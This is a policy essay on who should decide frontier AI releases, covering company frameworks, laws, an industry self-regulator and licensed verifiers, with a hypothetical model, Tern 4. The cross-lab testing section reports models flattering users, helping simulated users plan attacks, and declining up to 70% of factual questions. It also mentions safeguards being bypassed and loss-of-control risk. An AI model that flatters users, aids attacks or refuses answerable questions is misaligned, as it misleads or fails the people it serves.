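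Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

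Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that rivals' models already expose the world to much of the same danger. Requiring both approvals is sensible here because a company in a race will find that argument tempting. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

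The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives the release decision to a corporate committee. Once a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, it can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body accepts the safety case for it.

### What the law adds

Developers wrote these frameworks voluntarily, and legislators later built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

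The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice. Under the code, the developer sets criteria for acceptable risk and decides, before putting a model on the market, whether it meets them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company decides whether a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI considers the model's abilities, the likely scale and probability of harm, and the strength of the safeguards, and leaves a margin for error. It then records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees this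 work for the EU.

The European Commission's AI Office can challenge the developer's conclusion. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer still does not need the office's permission to launch.

SB 53 gives California less power. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois also require a framework, disclosure and incident reports. None of the three laws requires developers to ask for permission before releasing a model.

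These laws still make a developer's promises legally binding for as long as they stay in its framework. In California, Tern Labs could define "real help" as it liked, decide that four failures were acceptable and launch on 1 March. But if its framework promised 200 attempts and it made only 20, the state could take it to court. Before the law, the company could have quietly dropped that promise.

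The laws can also make a developer consider smaller disasters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The document OpenAI wrote for California and the EU covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in losses would meet the second threshold but fall far short of the first.

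None of the American laws delegates release authority, because none of these states has claimed a power to approve models. The laws regulate how companies use a freedom they already have, so "regulated discretion" is a better description. The European system comes closer to delegation. The Commission can take a model off the market, but it keeps that power for itself. A developer launches a model in its own name, whereas a company designee who approves an aircraft part acts for the aviation regulator. The EU does largely delegate the standard, because the developer writes the criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

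### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation instead of a permit for each model. The law would apply to a company because of its size or spending and cover its conduct as a whole. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

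Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can judge it once. A bank's product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because users keep finding new ways round its safeguards and the developer has to keep watching for them. If they are right, an approval of Tern 4 on 1 March matters less than whether anyone at Tern Labs notices the trick in April.

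Their second argument is that it is hard to write a law that picks out dangerous models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could write code better than many larger ones. It would almost certainly have fallen below the computing threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. If the threshold were based on dangerous abilities instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them, which would not work with a threshold based on spending.

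Some risks also come from the company rather than from any one model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, a foreign government might steal a training method, or two models that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. A review of Tern 4 alone could miss all of these.

This is a good argument against relying on approval of individual models, but it does not show that the developer should make the final decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be. A regulator could supervise Tern Labs as a company and still have the power to block Tern 4. Their spending threshold would also miss a smaller company that adapted a downloaded model for a dangerous purpose.

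### Changing the rules

Developers can rewrite their own rules, and have sometimes loosened them. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Its revised framework let it consider releasing even a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would make the world more dangerous anyway, which would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards only if it confirms that the rival's release has happened, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

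Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The company said that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

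Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make a strong case for safety and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is where outsiders would most want a firm promise. The company could still pause, as it did in November, but its policy would not require it to.

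Smaller changes are harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Its next policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that the shorter one had pushed staff to test often instead of thoroughly. That reason is plausible, and the company volunteered the lapse, but a business that misses a regulator's deadline is not normally allowed to double it.

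Anthropic's handling of another threshold reflects better on the company. The threshold is met if AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic treats as a serious warning. In July 2026 it narrowed the definition so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared in a securities filing four months later that it had met the threshold anyway, based on what it expected from future models. This makes it unlikely that the company narrowed the definition only to avoid meeting the threshold.

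Developers can make changes like these without an outsider's approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. OpenAI's legal staff oversee changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the company publishes important ones, with reasons, within 30 days. Critics can object once a change is published, but the new rule may already apply by then.

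### What outsiders can see

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a developer applied its rules well. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, but the public version can omit trade secrets and sensitive security details. The company must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the omissions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release, and the company may decide before they finish.

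*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group. But in November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to the company. They can examine its safeguards and monitoring, which should make it harder to hide a bad test result, but OpenAI still makes the release decision.

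Many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Their doubts complicate the claim that the developer knows best, because the employees who best understand a model may disagree with the chief executive who decides whether to release it.

Even perfect disclosure would not settle whose interests the decision serves. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, stresses the need to ensure that AI companies decide in the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Supporters of government control make the same point, which applies even to a developer with excellent tests.

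### The developers' own requests for rules

On 30 November, two months after the September accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than self-policing. He called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed that companies have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that officials be able to stop a training run or a release. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that only a law would make every company comply.

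The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued that there should be shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and that companies should have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

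These requests weaken the case for leaving the decision entirely with developers. Anthropic's February rewrite rested on the claim that one company cannot hold back safely while its rivals continue, and a law that binds every company would address that problem. Amodei's proposals would still let a developer test its own model and make the first decision, but the government could overrule it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. The developers do have a commercial interest in such rules, so their support alone does not show that the rules are wise. Exempting startups would answer much of his objection, but it would also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter. VandeHei and Allen note that such models have long worried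 safety advocates.

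## The case for an industry body that judges its own members

David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, but he had seen merit in an earlier proposal from Demis Hassabis for an industry-run regulator. As Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?*, Sacks thought such a body would be better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. It would move the release decision from the individual developer to an organisation that all the leading developers belong to. Most supporters want to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell investments for customers.

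### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has generally required brokers to join an SRO since 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer. A broker therefore cannot escape a rule by resigning, and expulsion can put it out of business. FINRA's more than 3,200 member firms pay for its work.

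Suppose FINRA wants brokers to record every call in which they recommend a risky investment. Its staff draft the rule and its board adopts it, but the rule normally takes effect only if the SEC approves it after asking for public comment. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. If FINRA accuses a broker of failing to record calls, a hearing panel decides the case. The broker can appeal to a higher panel inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

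FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have material business ties to a member firm, and 10 industry governors (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). The public majority is so thin that the industry would control the board if two public governors regularly voted with it.

FINRA does not normally approve an investment before a broker sells it. It admits firms to the business and punishes misconduct, mostly after it has happened. A body that had to clear Tern 4 before 1 March would be doing something FINRA has little experience of.

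### Four proposals

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). In July, Hassabis made a similar proposal in his own name in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government plan. Claims Journal also ran the story, as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had suggested a self-regulatory organization for AI in April, published the most detailed design on 30 July.

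| Proposal | Supervisor | What a developer does before release | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Declares that it has followed its own safety framework | Industry |
| Hassabis | Federal government, agency not named | Shares the model voluntarily, and later has to pass the body's tests | Mostly industry |
| Bessent plan | SEC | Unclear | Unclear |
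| Thomas | New agency built from part of CAISI | Passes the body's safety evaluations, even for a model that only its staff will use | Levy on providers of computing power |

Google's proposal is the least demanding for developers. Each would publish a safety framework and, before releasing a "materially new" model, self-certify to the FARO that it had followed the framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Once a year, an outside auditor would review a predefined set of documents to check whether the company had followed its procedures. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO confidentially. If an auditor objected to how Tern Labs had tested Tern 4, the public might never learn of it. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

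Google would define frontier models by their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This leaves out loss of control, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's June framework. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objected that Google was "helping define what counts as an AI problem". Google also cites the American Medical Association as a precedent, but it is a poor one because state boards license doctors, and doctors need not join the association.

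Hassabis goes further and proposes what amounts to a licence. Developers would start by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. He wants the body to write some tests that developers never see, so that they cannot train models to pass them, and to update its tests perhaps every quarter. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority and ideally to be running before the end of the year.

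Amodei preferred a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, accepted the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but told Hassabis's supporters that they needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one.

Outsiders know much less about the Bessent plan. In mid-July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it and Trump had not yet seen it. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. The agency has long overseen SROs, but it lacks the experts and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

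In Thomas's own design, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, and only the board could remove one. The supervisor could give the body a deadline to write a rule on a particular subject, and write the rule itself if the body's version was inadequate. After the trick against Tern 4 in April, for instance, it might give the body 60 days to decide how often developers must re-test their safeguards. The developers would probably rather write that rule than have officials write it. The body would carry out examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, while the supervisor concentrated on suspensions and large fines.

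Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its share. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, more than 13 times CAISI's budget. The body would still depend partly on its members' money, because Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop AI models.

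### The developers' own plan

In September Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began to act without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three had discussed a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing that month. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

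The latest detailed accounts date from late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, with no government oversight. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's account in Chinese, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes that failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

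The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, how it would divide that work with CAISI, or who its members would be. 李 reported that the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers, but the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

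The authority would lack a supervising agency and compulsory membership, two of the features that give FINRA its power. Tern Labs could decline to join, or leave when it disliked a verdict. The authority may also start too late for its first obvious use, which is certifying external auditors. Six companies have promised Trump's task force that they will hire such auditors by 31 December 2026, and the authority may not be running by then.

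### Pay, speed and shared knowledge

An industry body could afford to hire people a government agency usually cannot. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but it has repeatedly chosen to create SROs instead.

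A body with access to every developer's models could also compare them. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic itself had to show that weaker models could find the same software flaws. An industry body could have tried the technique on every developer's models within days, so officials would not have had to rely on the word of the company under suspicion.

Supporters also expect such a body to change its rules faster than an agency can, but its speed would depend on how closely the supervisor reviews each change. The SEC normally has 45 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to decide on it, but a contested decision can take up to 240. If the body Hassabis proposes updated its tests every 90 days and each update went through the longer process, the tests would be out of date before anyone could use them. The supervisor could instead approve a general method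 and let the body change individual tests. That would be faster, but it would leave the body with much of the power to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the supervision to grow anyway, because it did for brokers and stock exchanges. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review the exchanges' decisions, change their rules and enforce the law directly. An AI body that could block a product worth billions of dollars would attract at least as much supervision, partly because the Constitution limits how far a private body can use government power without official control.

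Cato would therefore create several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would write and run the tests, but any decision to suspend a release would have to involve a federal agency. But a general-purpose model like Tern 4 might need to pass every body's tests, and no existing agency is the obvious one to oversee the risk that a model escapes its developer's control.

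### Independence from the president and from the industry

Thomas argues that a private board would be harder for a president to control than an agency. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents have been able to remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but they could not remove a private board's governors. If such a board had judged Fable 5, Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War might have mattered less.

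But Thomas's supervisor would answer to the president. The supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, and could veto new governors. A hostile administration could use those powers to pressure the body, and it would still have export controls. An industry body would help by making political interference slower and more visible, but it would not prevent it.

An industry body's independence from the industry is also doubtful. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers that fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. They do not think a majority of public governors solves the problem, because those governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

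Nguyen and colleagues would split the work instead. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as "safe", developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the testing. Developers would have to promise funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models. This is better protection than board seats alone, since a company could not quietly shut out an evaluator it disliked. However, Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the outside money.

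Their other main objection is that nobody, including government reviewers, has a settled science of testing frontier models yet. Tern 4 failed in four of 200 attempts, a rate of 2%. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what attackers would try, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. A certificate marked "passed" leaves out that range, and the model may change the following week. They recommend certifying a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead, and describing early results as provisional. A body that followed this advice could still have to make a yes-or-no decision on 1 March.

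### FINRA's own record

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to obey the rules.

FINRA gained a new power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", but in the first year it did not apply the label to any firm. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. FINRA's total of zero is striking even though SLCG's list may be too long, since SLCG advises law firms that bring cases about investments and worked from public information.

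*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides broader evidence from the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA had published much of this information itself, yet it allowed many of these advisers to keep working.

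The SEC might not have done better alone. It failed for years to stop Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the largest in history, despite repeated warnings. FINRA's record suggests that an SRO can handle many routine cases but may be too lenient with its members, and an AI body would deal with much larger harms.

An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. Losing one broker's fees barely affects FINRA's income, but a body with five equal funders would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Hoefer, who supports an SRO for AI, accepts that this makes capture a greater danger. He would bar members from deciding which companies the rules cover and require Congress to vote again on the whole system after five years. Thomas is more optimistic because developers want someone to scrutinise their rivals.

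### When rivals test each other

Direct peer review relies on that rivalry, since developers test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in early summer 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks meant to get past their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined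 to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The two companies could find faults in each other's models and were willing to publish them. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. Each company's access to the other's models also depended on goodwill. A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service, although it told Wired that safety testing could continue.

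In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed a much larger exercise in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" would let rivals test their models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Suppose a rival called Heron AI had to test Tern 4 in February. Heron would have good reasons to look hard for faults, since a month's delay would win it some of Tern Labs' customers and a disaster caused by Tern 4 could lead to strict new laws for everyone. But Tern Labs will test Heron's next model in May. If each company expects to lose as much from a harsh review as it gains from giving one, both are better off reviewing each other leniently, and they can reach that understanding without discussing it. A company that expects to be well ahead by May might instead exaggerate a fault.

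American nuclear power companies have long inspected each other's plants, through an institute they set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But most of them were local monopolies at the time, so they had little to gain from a bad report on another company, and a government regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. Thomas would leave testing to the SRO's full-time staff, and use employees on loan from developers only to help draft the rules. That would keep much of the shared expertise without asking one company to judge another's launch.

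### Antitrust law

All of these arrangements require competitors to cooperate, which can break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers can usually share a method for testing safeguards, because sharing it does not stop them from competing. An agreement to hold back new models is much riskier, because it gives customers less than free competition would.

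Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. Developers that agreed to delay their models because a race is unsafe would make a similar argument.

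Government supervision can change the outcome of an antitrust case. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Dallas broker and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC actively supervised them. The three developers' planned authority would have no supervisor, so if it tried to keep a company's model off the market, its case would be closer to *Silver*.

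On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Speeches alone are weak evidence of an agreement, since several executives can favour a slowdown without agreeing to one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A signed charter for a standards body would be much better evidence of an agreement, but its legality would depend on what it required.

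Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Thomas wants Congress to include an antitrust exception in the law that creates the SRO. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but developers would probably want firmer protection before agreeing to the coordinated slowdown Hassabis has in mind.

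## The case for private verifiers licensed by government

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private auditor that a government licenses to check a developer's safety claims. Unlike the standards authority planned by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, an IVO would not belong to the developers it judges, and several IVOs would compete for work. According to Hashim and colleagues, two of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely on IVOs.

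### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the government would set the goals of regulation, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

For Tern 4, the government's goal might be that the model gives unskilled users no real help in breaking into company networks. One private regulator might have experts attack the safeguards for two weeks. Another might write software that tries to break them 100,000 times overnight, and a third might mainly monitor what customers do after launch. Tern Labs would hire one of them, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept missing the goal. Officials would need some way to tell whether a developer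 had met the goal, but they would not need to know in advance which method works best.

### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the case for regulating companies instead of models, proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer meets a "heightened standard of care". A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over harm) when the harm came from users misusing its models.

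If Tern Labs had a certificate and criminals used Tern 4 against a hospital, the hospital could not sue the company for carelessness, though it could still sue the criminals. The certificate would not protect the company from claims under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

Ball wants several private bodies with different prices, technical standards and methods of checking, because he thinks nobody yet knows which approach is best. Developers could also share safety information with each other through such a body, with less antitrust risk than by sharing it directly. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers will join only if it is better for them than the current system.

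A drawback of this last feature is that the hospital would lose its claim because of a certificate from a body that Tern Labs selected, an exchange the hospital never agreed to. The scheme also does little about developers that do not fear lawsuits, since they have no reason to join. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies, but the bills in Congress deal with careless developers more directly, by making verification compulsory for the largest companies.

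### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) wrote the first of these texts, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, as a House discussion draft dated 2 June. They replaced it in July with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill tracker LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in its entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

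| | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | Director of CAISI | Under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post |
| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses the verifier | Developer | Developer |
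| Routine reports | Twice a year, to CAISI | At least every six months, to the under secretary and the developer at the same time |
| If an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | Report within 7 days | Report within 7 days |
| If catastrophe seems imminent | Referral to attorneys general within 7 days | Referral to the commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |

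Both texts require the developer to "retain" a verifier, which in practice means choosing and paying it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, estimates that only about five companies are large enough to need one. Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but nobody would have to judge whether those frameworks were adequate. The under secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). If the cost of training a dangerous model fell, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the additional companies that could afford to train one.

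To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every element adequate. Once licensed, the verifier would assess a developer's framework and internal management, and how the developer monitors and responds to risks. The bill covers both the models a developer releases and those that only its staff use.

Under the July bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Tern 4 would bring $3 billion a year in benefits, and the worst plausible attack using it would cost $500 billion. If the verifier multiplied cost by probability, Tern 4 would pass as long as the yearly chance of such an attack was below 0.6%. A verifier that estimated the chance at 0.1% would approve Tern Labs' precautions, while one that estimated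 it at 1% would reject them. Testers have no settled way to tell those two probabilities apart, so the verifier would have wide discretion even though Congress had written the standard.

### Whether anyone must decide before launch

In a memo for Third Way, Sexton correctly objected that neither of the earlier drafts required a decision before a model's launch. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, but it does not need anyone's approval. The verifier assesses the company on its own schedule.

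Suppose the July bill were already in force and Tern Labs' verifier filed a favourable report in December. Tern Labs could finish Tern 4 in February and launch it on 1 March, before the next routine report was due in June. If the verifier concluded on 10 April that the new trick had created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary by 13 April. The secretary could then suspend sales with a provisional order of up to 45 days, followed by a renewable final order of 90 days.

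The secretary could also issue such an order before a launch, or against a model still in development. The July bill therefore gives the secretary a veto, but sets no fixed point at which anyone must consider using it. The verifier can recommend changes but cannot block a release itself. After a recommendation, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that response is adequate. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the changes, but it directs the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

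The June draft was weaker than some of its supporters suggested. It provides only for fines and for injunctions that make a developer comply with the law, whereas the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* said an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. A court could intervene if Tern Labs broke its own published framework by launching Tern 4, but the attorney general would have a much harder case if the company had followed a poor framework.

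The July bill also addresses worries about political misuse. It would make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A directive like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it cited such a risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing another danger or one they did not call imminent.

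### The November revision and the MONITOR Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In September, ARI and other groups urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Trahan's November revision, which Obernolte did not formally sponsor, leaves stronger state laws in place. It still uses private verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

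Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called in September for the law to require independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill goes further and would require approval before companies release an advanced model. Sexton's objection therefore still applies to the FRONTIER Act but not to MONITOR.

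Combining verifiers with compulsory approval would mean that a slow verifier could delay a release. Under the July bill, Tern 4 could launch while the verifier was still working. If approval depended on the verifier's report, Tern 4 would have to wait, and Tern Labs would have a strong reason to prefer the fastest verifier.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

No licensed verifier of this kind exists yet, but two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

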